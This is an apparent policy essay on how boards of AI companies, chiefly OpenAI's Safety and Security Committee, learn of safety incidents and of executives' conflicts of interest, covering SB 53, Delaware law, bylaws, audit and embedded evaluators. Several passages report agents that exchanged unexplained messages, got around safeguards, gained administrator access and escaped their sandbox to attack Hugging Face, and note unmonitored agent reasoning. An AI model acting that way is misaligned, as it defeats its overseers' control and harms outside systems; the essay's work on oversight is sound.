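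The law defines a critical incident narrowly, mostly as an event that kills or injures someone, or harm from a catastrophic risk. It sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack, because nobody was hurt and the law excludes the kind of test the company was running.

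That is probably right, but the exclusion is slightly narrower than KQED suggests. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The exclusion applies to this category only when the developer designed the test to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not to see whether agents would evade OpenAI's own controls, and the first messages appeared in ordinary training. A state lawyer could therefore argue that the attack was reportable, but would still have to show deception and a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which might be difficult.

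The law requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Such a summary could easily leave out a near miss.

Executives who used SB 53's definition to decide what to report to directors would have told the SSC nothing about the events of May and June, and perhaps nothing about the attack itself. *Marchand* suggests that satisfying a regulator would be a poor defence, since Blue Bell had regulators and its directors still did not know about the listeria.

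### A clock for directors

The 15-day deadline is also too long for a board. A report would have been due on July 12 if the clock had started with the June 27 alert, and on July 20 if it had started with the July 5 discovery. By July 12 the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems, and July 20 was the day OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. A state office can wait that long if it mainly wants to learn from incidents, but a safety committee may have to decide whether a test should continue.

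A three-day deadline would have been better, because the SSC would have heard about the June 27 alert by June 30, a week before the tests restarted. European data-protection law gives companies the same 72 hours to tell regulators about a breach of personal data, so a large company can meet such a deadline. But for the discovery made on July 5, the deadline would have been July 8, one day after the restart. The company should therefore also have to tell the committee before it resumes whatever it stopped.

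These considerations suggest something like the following rules.

| Event | When the committee should hear | What that would have meant in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches outside systems without permission | The chair by phone the same day, all members within 24 hours | The SSC hears in late May, when a team sees forbidden internet access |
| A model gets around a safeguard but stays inside the company | All members within 72 hours, and always before a restart | The SSC hears about the agents' administrator access before July 7 |
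| A model does something nobody can explain | In a monthly list, or within 72 hours if it happens again | The SSC hears about the messages by June 30 |

The deadline for reporting an event should run from when an employee first sees it, not from when a leader decides it is important. Otherwise, the on-call staff's judgement on June 27 would have kept the deadline from starting. OpenAI has already accepted similar reasoning internally. Under its new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It would be consistent to tell the SSC's chair about any such alert that staff still can't explain by the end of the day. In its published plan for escalating incidents, OpenAI promises clearer rules on who must respond and who can approve a restart, but sets no deadline for telling the committee.

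Staff can first send the board a four-sentence notice covering what they saw, whether it is still happening, what they have stopped, and when they will report again. The explanation can follow in a week or two, because responders in the middle of an emergency will not want to write a board paper and their first theory may be wrong.

For a near miss, the later report should explain what prevented the harm. On May 8, for example, an OpenAI agent tried to get around its network restrictions and failed. If a safeguard stopped it as designed, the directors have some reason to trust that safeguard. If the agent happened to try the wrong method, they have reason to expect another attempt to succeed, as one did 18 days later.

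Such rules would produce some false alarms, but probably a manageable number. Even if all of the 80-odd cases in California's complaint had happened within one year, the SSC would have received about three short notices every two weeks. The chair could read those in a few minutes and decide which the other members needed to discuss.

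## Which outside interests must executives disclose?

Directors who judge a test result or an incident report also need to know what the executive presenting it stands to gain. Company law has detailed disclosure rules for conflicted transactions, in which a company does business with one of its directors or officers, or with a firm in which that person has an interest. It provides much less guidance on decisions such as releasing a model, where no insider is on the other side of a deal.

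### Section 144 in Delaware

Section 144 of Delaware's corporation statute doesn't order anyone to disclose anything. Instead it protects insiders who do, an arrangement lawyers call a safe harbor. Under the text as amended in 2025, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a court cannot award damages against a director or officer because of a conflict of interest in a transaction that meets any one of three conditions. (Stricter rules apply to controlling stockholders.)

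- Directors with no stake in the transaction approve it, knowing the material facts.
- Stockholders with no stake in it approve it in an informed and uncoerced vote.
- The transaction is fair to the corporation and its stockholders.

An insider who relies on the directors' approval of a deal must make sure that they know about the insider's interest or relationship and about the deal itself, including the insider's "involvement in the initiation, negotiation, or approval" of it. Every member of the board, or of the committee that decides, must know these facts. If most of the board has a conflict, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve or recommend the deal.

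The amendments took effect on March 25, 2025, but also cover earlier transactions unless a lawsuit was already pending in February 2025, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law* (2025). They could therefore protect deals OpenAI made in 2024.

Directors must also approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence. The Court of Chancery first interpreted those words in August 2026, in *Dodiya v. Franklin*. According to the complaint, which Vice Chancellor Will summarised, the chief executive of Whole Earth Brands leaked confidential information to his father's company, which then proposed a merger. The board found out but later let him see information about the sale again. Goodwin's *When the Safe Harbor Is Not Safe* (2026) explains that the court thought restoring his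 access despite knowing about the leak could amount to gross negligence, and refused the safe harbor at that stage.

### A hidden stake on the buyer's side

In 1986 HMG, a Florida property company, sold part of its interest in 34 commercial properties to a group led by one of its directors, Norman Fieber. Fieber disclosed that he was buying and abstained from the board's vote. Lee Gray, HMG's president and also a director, negotiated for the company. Neither man told the other directors that Gray was investing on Fieber's side through a family partnership called Martine. HMG found out ten years later, when a property manager asked for the partners' names for a tax filing.

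In *HMG/Courtland Properties, Inc. v. Gray* (1999), Vice Chancellor Leo Strine of the Court of Chancery found both men liable for fraud. Gray had urged his colleagues to accept $350,000 as the value of the first property, telling them "It's really been tough and we should take it." An appraisal two years earlier had valued it at $391,000 with its existing lease and $711,800 without one. Martine put $55,000 into that purchase and $300,000 into the larger one that followed.

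Gray said he had decided not to mention the investment because he thought it was immaterial. Strine held that an insider who is secretly on both sides of a deal cannot rely on that defence. He added that any reasonable director would want to know if the company's negotiator had a stake in the buyer, and he thought this was "almost too obvious to need stating".

HMG had also tried to take this judgement away from its directors. In an annual questionnaire, it told them to list every deal they had with HMG, even those they thought unimportant, so that its lawyers could decide which ones mattered. The questionnaire also covered indirect interests and close relatives. Neither Gray nor Fieber mentioned Martine in it for about ten years.

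Fieber's liability is more instructive for a board because he had been open about his own stake. He claimed he thought Martine belonged to Gray's family, not Gray himself. Strine didn't see why that mattered, since Gray would have protected his mother's and sister's money as keenly as his own. In November 1986, Fieber received a letter that Gray had signed as a partner in Martine. Telling the board then would have partly made up for his earlier silence, but he didn't. A director who knows about a colleague's hidden interest must therefore report it, and must correct the record when new facts come out.

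The men also argued that the price was fair. Strine accepted that it was at the low end of a reasonable range, but thought HMG would have done better if it had known about Gray's interest, because it would have taken him off the negotiations, ordered new appraisals and looked for other buyers.

A useful disclosure covers who holds the interest, including relatives and partnerships, how much it is worth, who is on the other side of the deal, and what part the executive has played in it so far. The size needs context because a $300,000 stake means little to a billionaire, while a small contract can greatly change the value of a large stake. The executive also has to update the disclosure if the stake grows, a relative invests or the terms change.

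### California's rule for charities

Delaware accepts either informed approval or fairness, but California generally requires both for charities. Under section 5233 of California's Corporations Code, a charity's deal counts as self-dealing if one of its directors has a material financial interest in it, unless the deal meets one of the statute's exceptions. The Nonprofit Law Blog's *California Nonprofit Law* explains that one exception is approval by the attorney general or a court. Otherwise, the board must normally approve the deal in advance, knowing the material facts and without counting the interested director's vote. The deal must also be fair, and the board must have looked into whether the charity could get better terms elsewhere.

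The state also rewards disclosure. Under the California Attorney General's regulations, the two-year limit for suing over self-dealing starts only when the attorney general receives written notice of the deal.

Section 5233 probably does not bind the OpenAI Foundation, which has its headquarters in California but is incorporated in Delaware. The section governs charities incorporated under California law, and courts normally apply the law of the state of incorporation to a corporation's internal affairs. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could still negotiate over the restructuring because his office supervises the charitable assets of out-of-state charities that operate in California.

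The section would also miss most of the transactions that worry OpenAI's critics. It covers only directors' interests and only deals to which the charity itself is a party, whereas OpenAI Group signs the contracts for chips and electricity. It also exempts a board's decisions about directors' pay, according to the text in FindHOALaw's *Corporations Code Section 5233. “Self-Dealing” Transactions; Interested Directors*. Delaware's section 144 also covers officers and the deals of subsidiaries.

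### Who owned the OpenAI Startup Fund?

Sam Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, until 2024. He had raised its money from outside investors and made its investment decisions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* (2024). Inquirer Business' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* reports that the fund raised $175 million from partners such as Microsoft and that OpenAI itself was not an investor. A filing of March 29, 2024 moved control to Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund. OpenAI called the original structure temporary and said Altman had no financial interest in the fund.

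Altman repeated this under oath in *Musk v. Altman*, testifying that he had never received any money from the fund (Lopatto and Field, 2026). He said he had "temporarily" served as its general partner, the person who legally runs such a fund, because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity and appointing anyone else would have created a tax problem.

That may explain why Altman held the role, but not why the outside directors didn't know about it. One witness at the trial, quoted by Rude Vulture, said "we learned that Sam was the owner of the fund" during a back-and-forth about it. Section 144 covers an insider who is a partner or manager of another organisation as well as one who profits from it, so Altman would have needed to disclose his role before relying on the safe harbor for any deal between OpenAI and the fund.

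When the directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, he still legally owned a fund that carried OpenAI's name and held its partners' money. A board would also want to know about such ownership before deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive.

### Altman's stakes in OpenAI's partners

In December 2023 an OpenAI spokeswoman told Fortune (2023) that Altman "maintains transparency with the board about his occasional investments" and followed a process for managing conflicts of interest. But former directors recalled knowing little about his investments and being unable to work out how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in a letter from the House Oversight Committee (2026).

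"Occasional" was also an understatement. A document shown at the trial listed Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The holdings were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). His stake in Helion, which is trying to build a fusion power plant, accounted for about $1.7 billion. He also held stakes of $633 million in Stripe, a payments company, and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing.

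Altman testified that he recused himself from deals with companies in which he had invested. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked what recusal meant at Helion, where Altman owned about a third of the shares and had chaired the board since 2015. According to GeekWire, Altman answered that his recusal covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". But he had asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion, and had vouched for the idea. OpenAI and Helion signed an agreement on future energy supplies in 2024.

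Altman therefore recused himself after he had started the process. Section 144 allows this if the directors who approve the deal know about it. OpenAI's 2022 board knew that Altman had suggested Helion, because he had suggested it to them. But most of those directors had left by 2024, so the safe harbor would depend on whether someone had told their successors.

In 2026 Altman reportedly proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a price that would have valued Helion at $35 billion, more than six times its previous value according to the House committee's letter. That price would have raised the paper value of Altman's stake from about $1.65 billion to more than $10 billion. A director told only that the chief executive owned Helion shares and that OpenAI might invest $500 million would have badly underestimated his potential gain, which was many times the size of the investment.

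Helion's spokesperson told GeekWire that Altman had recused himself from the potential deal and left Helion's board in March so that the companies could explore working together. Altman testified that OpenAI had never bought or received any power from Helion.

Altman took a more active part in a 2024 deal with Reddit, which GeekWire reported was worth $200 million. His Reddit shares were worth more than $600 million when the company went public that year. Altman said that the board had asked him to take part because he knew the most about the dispute behind the deal, that other people were in the room, and that the board approved the final terms. If so, his position was very different from Gray's, because the directors knew about his stake and chose him anyway. But disclosing a stake doesn't change a negotiator's incentives, so the directors would still have needed an independent view of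 the price.

Altman held a stake of only $3.2 million in Cerebras, a chip maker with a contract to supply OpenAI that Reuters puts at $10 billion and *OpenAI Report Card* at $20 billion. The stake is less than a thousandth of his estimated $4 billion fortune and probably too small to affect his judgement. But *OpenAI Report Card* adds that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the director Adam D'Angelo also held shares. Before voting, the board would need to know the size of every insider's stake to work out which directors were disinterested.

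Brockman also owns part of Altman's family fund and stakes in two start-ups that Altman has backed, according to the House committee's letter. Gray and Fieber had a similar habit of investing in each other's projects. A board that wants Brockman's opinion of something Altman has proposed should know that the two men share investments.

### The inquiries of 2026

The House committee asked Altman for OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies and all records of the audit committee that reviews directors' and officers' conflicts. OpenAI's board reportedly set up that committee after Altman's return but never published details of its work. Ten Republican state attorneys general also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share sales at the federal level, to examine OpenAI before its planned public offering. The commission declined to comment.

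Altman rejected the claims of self-dealing, and KTVU reported that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI before the judge dismissed Musk's lawsuit. The outcome favors Altman, but the suit did not require a ruling on each of these disclosures. The audit committee's minutes would be much better evidence of what he told the board and when.

### Directors whose firms are customers

Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, is chief executive of Sierra, an AI company that *OpenAI Report Card* identifies as an OpenAI "Frontier Partner". David Vélez and Robin Vince, who also sit on both boards, run financial companies that buy OpenAI's products. *Not For Private Gain* points out that these companies are significant enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website.

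A large company's directors often run firms that buy from it, and banning such ties would exclude many capable people. The restructuring agreements require a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent but let the board decide whether an outside relationship compromises a director's independence. The board can judge this only if it knows details such as how much the firm pays OpenAI, whether it gets a discount or early access, and how much of its business depends on the next model. A US court ordered similar disclosure in the Sibley Hospital case, where a charity's trustees had ties to the banks that held its money.

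A customer's interests can also favor a release or weigh against it. A bank that has built its customer service around OpenAI's models may want the new one quickly, but it may also fear what criminals could do with a model that is good at hacking.

### Anthropic's securities filing

Anthropic's share sale brought it under federal rules on related-party transactions. A company's registration statement must generally describe any deal above $120,000 in which a director, an executive, a large stockholder or a close relative has a material interest. The statement must name the person, give the amounts and explain how the company reviews such deals. OpenAI would face the same rules if it sold shares to the public.

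Anthropic's directors should not treat this part of the filing as a complete list of executives' interests. The rules usually exempt someone whose only connection to the other company is a seat on its board, or a stake that comes to less than 10% when combined with other insiders' stakes. Altman's third of Helion would be too large for that exemption. An Anthropic executive with 2% of a chip supplier could be left out, although that stake would be worth $400 million if the supplier were worth $20 billion. Vas Narasimhan could not use the exemption for board seats if the drug company Novartis bought Anthropic's products, because he is its chief executive.

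The filing also covers only transactions, so a job offer might not appear in it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar moved from Anthropic's trust to an executive post at the company. When a trustee starts discussing such a move, the other trustees need to know immediately, because the trustee is negotiating for a job with people the trust is supposed to help oversee.

### When no transaction is before the board

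Section 144 does not apply to a decision to release a model, because there is no buyer or seller on the other side. Even for transactions, the statute's definition of a material interest excludes benefits that go to stockholders generally. This makes sense in an ordinary company, which gives executives shares so that they will want what the stockholders want.

At OpenAI, the mission-only rule reverses this reasoning, because the executives who advise directors on safety may have fortunes that depend on the returns the directors must ignore. Brockman disclosed at the trial that his OpenAI stake was worth about $30 billion, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) put the company's value at $852 billion. If delaying a model reduced that value by 1%, Brockman would lose about $300 million on paper, while an employee with $1 million in shares would lose $10,000.

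Shares can also make an executive more careful, since a disaster would reduce their value. A planned sale weakens that incentive. Suppose an executive intends to sell $100 million of shares in March and the safety committee votes on a release in February. A delay that lowers the price by 5% would cost the executive $5 million, while an accident the following year would not affect the proceeds of the sale. Executives of public companies must report their sales, but usually only after making them, which is too late to inform the committee's vote.

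A stake in a supplier usually has a weaker effect on a release decision. Altman testified that he spends "a huge percentage" of his time securing energy and computing power. As an owner of Helion, he would probably benefit if AI companies needed more electricity, even if OpenAI never bought any from it. One model's launch date would hardly affect that demand, but a decision to double OpenAI's computing capacity before its safeguards were ready might raise it a good deal.

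The legal case for disclosing such interests rests on the test of what is material to directors. *Haley* supports it, because the hidden pay proposal mattered for what directors could have learned about Haley, who was advising them. But he was negotiating a merger, and no court appears to have applied the same reasoning to an executive's shares when a board votes on safety.

### Does it matter if everyone has shares?

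An executive could reply that the directors already know this. Nearly everyone who works at a leading AI company has shares in it, including the engineers who run the safety tests. If a committee discounted the advice of every shareholder, it would have almost nobody left to ask. People also act against their financial interests. Ilya Sutskever had a financial stake in OpenAI when he voted to dismiss Altman, and most of the company's employees then threatened to leave.

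This is a good argument against disqualifying people or notifying the committee whenever an employee receives shares, but a weaker one for telling directors nothing. Directors can know that executives have shares without knowing that one of them has $30 billion's worth, plans to sell next month or will get a bonus if the model ships by June. An interest that everyone has is also harder to correct for, because colleagues checking each other's work may all be biased in the same direction.

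An executive's answer to a question about equity can leave out indirect interests. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. At the trial he confirmed an indirect interest through Y Combinator, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported. According to Tech Brew, Molo suggested that Altman had misled the Senate, and Altman's lawyers complained of "unsubstantiated allegations". The interest had reportedly been on OpenAI's website for years, so Altman was hardly hiding it. But a form like HMG's, which covered any interest "direct or indirect", would have left less room for argument.

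A safety committee could use a similar form once a year for the dozen or so executives who advise it, and require them to report planned share sales, launch bonuses and new outside stakes as they arise. Recusal, the usual remedy for a conflicted transaction, would rarely work here, because a chief executive can't stay out of every decision about the company's main product. The committee would have to seek advice from other people instead. If the executive presenting the test results was due to sell shares the week after the launch, the committee could also ask to hear from the head of testing or an outside reviewer.

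## How can a board make sure it is told, and respond when it is not?

The committee can make its own rule that executives must report their share sales on a form. A board can write similar rules for test results and incidents without waiting for a court or a legislature. It can also arrange to hear from people other than the chief executive, and decide in advance how to respond if an executive still hides something.

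### A duty to inform in the bylaws

Delaware's statute leaves officers' duties almost entirely to the board and the bylaws, the internal rules that rank below a corporation's charter. O'Hare doubted that judges had created any general duty to inform the board, and wanted every public company to write one into its bylaws.

Under O'Hare's model text, the chief executive and the chief financial officer must promptly tell directors everything they need to know to run the company and meet their legal duties. "Promptly" means as soon as reasonably practicable after the officer realises that the board needs the information. She preferred it to "immediately" because an officer in the middle of a crisis may have more urgent work than writing to directors. The duty would also be continuous. Most public companies held six board meetings a year or fewer, so directors who heard from officers only before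 meetings could wait about eight weeks for important news.

O'Hare deliberately left out other officers. Most never deal with the board and would be afraid to go over the chief executive's head, and those who did comply might flood directors with duplicate reports. She also left out the word "material" because information a board needs to do its job is presumably material already, and the word would give officers an excuse to withhold information.

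A few large companies already had bylaws of this kind, but O'Hare thought them inadequate. Procter & Gamble's chief executive had to bring the board "such information as may be required", which leaves open who might require it. Wells Fargo's much broader bylaw covered "full information regarding the conditions and operations of the Company".

The model text would need several changes for a safety committee. At an AI company, the heads of safety and security know more of what the committee needs than the finance chief, who is an obvious choice where the main reports are accounts. At OpenAI, the text would have to name the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), because "the Board" in the bylaws of the public benefit corporation (PBC) would mean the PBC's own directors.

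The starting point for the deadline matters most. O'Hare's starts when the officer becomes aware that the board needs the information. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's leaders apparently never understood what the agents' messages meant, so under her wording none of them would have been late. Section 8.11 of the *Restatement* is stricter here, since it also covers facts an agent should know. O'Hare also avoided listing categories of information, because a list can leave something out. A safety bylaw could keep her general duty and add a list as a minimum. For OpenAI's PBC, it might read:

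> The chief executive, the head of safety and the head of security must promptly give the Safety and Security Committee all information it needs to decide whether to require safeguards or to stop the training, testing, use or release of a model. For events in the attached schedule, the deadlines run from when any employee first observes the event. An officer may rely on a colleague to report only after confirming that the committee has received the report.

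The PBC's directors could probably adopt this themselves. Stockholders can also propose bylaws, but Delaware's courts let them regulate only how a board makes decisions, without making those decisions for it. In *Gorman v. Salamone* (2015), the Court of Chancery struck down a stockholders' bylaw that would have let them dismiss officers. O'Hare thought courts would uphold a duty to inform because it helps the board manage the company.

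A plaintiff, or a board that wanted to discipline someone, would find a breach of the bylaw easier to prove than disloyalty. The bylaw would work best on executives who are busy, careless or unsure what directors want. An executive determined to conceal a test result could ignore the bylaw, and the board might never find out. After leaving OpenAI's board, Helen Toner called the chief executive a board's "main source of information about the company", in remarks quoted in Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024). A board that distrusts its chief executive therefore needs other sources of information.

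### Staff and lawyers who work for the board

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reported that the OpenAI Foundation had hired people for grantmaking and general operations but had not appointed a chief executive. It also asked whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

The Foundation could afford oversight staff. Its stake in OpenAI was worth close to $200 billion, and five people at $1 million a year each would cost 0.0025% of that annually. They could read the test results behind a summary, compare this month's board paper with the last one, and check whether the company had done what it promised.

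Paul Christiano brings the SSC more expertise. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, so he probably already thinks the committee should ask questions. But he is also a part-time director, and even with his expertise he doesn't have time to read thousands of pages of logs.

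Board staff would miss anything nobody wrote down and anything in systems they could not open. Standing access to the incident log and the test database would help them more than a right to request documents, because they would not have to know what to request.

The board needs its own lawyers when its interests may differ from the executives', because a company's legal department normally answers to the chief executive. In 2023, for example, a lawyer for the outside directors could have asked OpenAI's legal department directly whether it had excused a model from safety review.

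### Internal audit and the EU code

Many large companies employ internal auditors, who check whether the company's controls work and report to a committee of the board rather than to management. Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI companies should employ them too. He thought auditors could find weak risk management, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and be a contact for whistleblowers.

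Auditors are well suited to finding safeguards that have stopped working unnoticed. An auditor who asked for a list of OpenAI's tests and the monitors running on each could have found that no monitor covered the agents' reasoning. The same kind of check might have shortened the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifier, and neither check requires a theory of how models think.

But auditors mostly test existing controls, at intervals of months. They would probably be too slow for an escape that lasts five days, and they could overlook misbehaviour that no existing control covers. They can also interpret their job too narrowly. According to an investigation by Wells Fargo's own directors, the bank's large audit department did not think its role included finding the root cause of the sales misconduct.

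The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, also relies on internal audit. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to having a supervisory body, such as a board committee, oversee the most serious risks. They also commit to making someone, such as a head of internal audit, responsible for assuring that body that the company's processes work. They must give these people adequate staff, money and access to information, and maintain a culture in which employees can challenge decisions about risk without retaliation.

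The code would reveal if nobody at a company is responsible for telling the board about risk, but not whether what the board hears is true. Under the code, information could also go to the wrong directors. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives oversight for EU purposes to the directors of its Irish subsidiary, so an auditor's report to them could satisfy the code even if the SSC were told nothing.

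### Direct access to safety staff

The SSC apparently gets the Safety Advisory Group's conclusions through executives, but it could also meet privately with the head of safety testing, as audit committees meet auditors without management present. In an example O'Hare took from two Stanford researchers, Netflix went further by having a director attend the monthly meeting of its top seven executives. A director who did this at an AI company might hear people argue about a test result before anyone summarized the argument, although executives could still have the most sensitive conversations elsewhere.

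Access of this kind depends on the committee knowing whom to call. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained. Whoever is right, the company should have told the SSC about any change beforehand and named the people who would be doing the work.

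Staff must also feel safe speaking to the board. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then wrote to the SSC and two other bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure what the rules allowed. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation, which the SSC was supposed to oversee. Mikita Balesni had discussed his work on keeping models' reasoning readable with board members.

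The three denied leaking to the press and believed their dealings with outsiders were within the scope of their jobs. Jasmine Wang said she had opened an executive's sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes. This is only their side, and OpenAI may have had good reasons to dismiss them. But even a justified dismissal can frighten other employees if nobody explains it.

The committee could ask to hear from both sides before the company dismisses anyone who has advised the committee on safety. The chair could then check that the person was not being dismissed for telling the committee something, even if the committee had no power to veto the dismissal. The company could also state in writing what employees may send to the committee without permission.

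### Staff disclosures under SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which sets the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents to the state, also gives directors a way to learn of employees' concerns. A large developer must have an internal process through which certain employees can anonymously report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's rules for developers. The developer must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the developer doesn't have to share the report with that person.

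A chief executive therefore can't lawfully keep such a report from the board. This protection would help most when an employee has already raised a serious danger with a manager without result. The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring might have reached directors this way, if they had used the process and their warning had met the law's high threshold.

The process would miss many problems. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who sees something odd may have no right to use it. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the protections reach only people whose employment contracts come under California law. Many near misses would also fall below the threshold for a catastrophic risk. Quarterly reporting to directors may also be too slow. They might not see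 a report filed in late May until August, and the Hugging Face attack was over by mid-July.

The law refers to the developer's directors, which at OpenAI would ordinarily mean the PBC's board rather than the Foundation's. Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, should still get the quarterly reports because he has a right to whatever the PBC's board regularly receives. The company could avoid any doubt by sending the reports to the whole committee.

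### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations whose staff would examine its work from inside the company.

METR intends to search OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors missed. It will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Such a search might have caught the Hugging Face agents early, since their first messages to each other appeared in training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught them, because the trouble began much earlier in development.

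The SSC will get more from these assessments than the public does because it receives the complete findings. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI can ask for redactions in the public report, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The terms also let Transluce take disputes about access directly to the committee, so directors get information that no executive has edited.

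The assessors still have limited access. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Apollo has six people inside the company for four months. If they are contacted by an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other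 employees.

An assessor who reads training records may find strange messages between agents, but is much less likely to learn that on-call staff saw them and advised that the test could continue. Even if an employee tells Apollo about such a decision, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can still report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

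The four organisations also have different relationships with the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but thought it fell short of Altman's promise. He thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and he relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. An executive who tells the SSC that independent assessors reviewed a model should also mention these relationships.

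The SSC could improve the programme by deciding disputed requests for access itself, so that the executives under review do not control what the reviewers see. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. The committee could give the findings more influence by refusing to vote on a release until it had read the relevant ones.

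### A sample reporting schedule

The schedule below could accompany the bylaw. It keeps the deadlines for incidents proposed earlier and adds events that are not emergencies.

| Event | Who reports | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model reaches outside systems without permission | Head of security | SSC chair by phone, then all members | Same day; all members within 24 hours |
| A model gets around a safeguard but stays inside the company | Head of security | All members | 72 hours, and before any restart |
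| Early results suggest a model will reach a capability threshold | Head of safety | All members | 7 days |
| Staff find that a safeguard has not been working | Head of safety | All members | 72 hours; a list of affected decisions within 14 days |
| The company plans to start using a new model internally | Chief executive | All members | 7 days before use begins |
| The company wants to release a model | Head of safety, with written objections attached | All members | 14 days before the vote |
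| A safety lead resigns, or the company plans to dismiss one | Chief executive, and the employee separately | SSC chair | 24 hours after a resignation; before a dismissal |
| An executive plans a share sale or gains an outside interest | That executive | SSC chair and the board's lawyer | Before next advising the committee |
| A quarter ends | Internal audit | All members, without executives present | 14 days, with a list of missed deadlines |

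Having one named person responsible for each report matters more than the exact number of days, and it also avoids the duplicates O'Hare worried about. The chief executive should receive most of these reports at the same time as the committee. Some chief executives would see this as distrust, but finance chiefs have long worked with auditors who report to the board.

The last row is there because a board that knows a report was late can ask why before it has evidence of concealment.

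### Finding out what happened

Suppose an internal auditor discovers that the chief executive left a bad test result out of the board papers on a release. The board doesn't yet know whether this was deliberate, so it should first preserve the documents, then compare the minutes with what the executive had received by the date of the meeting. A director and a lawyer could do this in a few days. Meanwhile, the committee can refuse to approve further releases on that executive's word.

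A fuller inquiry needs directors with no stake in the outcome and lawyers the executive did not choose. They should interview the people who wrote the summary, let the executive answer the specific allegation, and record their findings in writing. OpenAI's review of the 2023 dismissal reportedly produced no such record. A board that expects a lawsuit can still write a chronology of the facts and keep it separate from the legal advice.

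The record should state whether the inquiry found a mistake or a deliberate decision to withhold information. If an executive misread an email, a better assistant may help prevent a repeat. It is more serious if an executive withheld a true result because they thought the directors would overreact, since the directors then had no chance to decide how to respond.

### Pay and authority

US stock exchanges require listed companies that correct their accounts to recover some of their executives' bonuses, even if the executives were not at fault. Hiding a test result would not trigger that rule, so a board that wants to recover pay from executives who conceal information has to write that power into their contracts beforehand. Canceling shares an executive has not yet earned is easier than recovering wages already paid, which California law restricts.

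By April 2017 Wells Fargo's board had cancelled or taken back about $69 million in pay from its chief executive, John Stumpf, and about $67 million from Carrie Tolstedt, the head of its retail bank. At OpenAI the same penalty would affect people very unequally. Altman has said he holds no equity directly, so there may be little to take from him. Greg Brockman's stake is worth about $30 billion, but a board probably couldn't take shares he already owns outright unless his contract allowed it.

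Taking away authority may work better. A board could remove the executive's power to approve risky tests, have the head of safety report to the committee, require a second signature on every safety paper, or take away the executive's seat on the board. These measures deal directly with the problem that directors can no longer rely on what the executive tells them, and they let the company keep the executive's other skills.

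An executive may resign rather than accept such limits. In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Brockman as its chairman but wanted him to stay as president, and he quit the same day. Still, it is harder to organise a revolt against a requirement for a second signature than against a dismissal.

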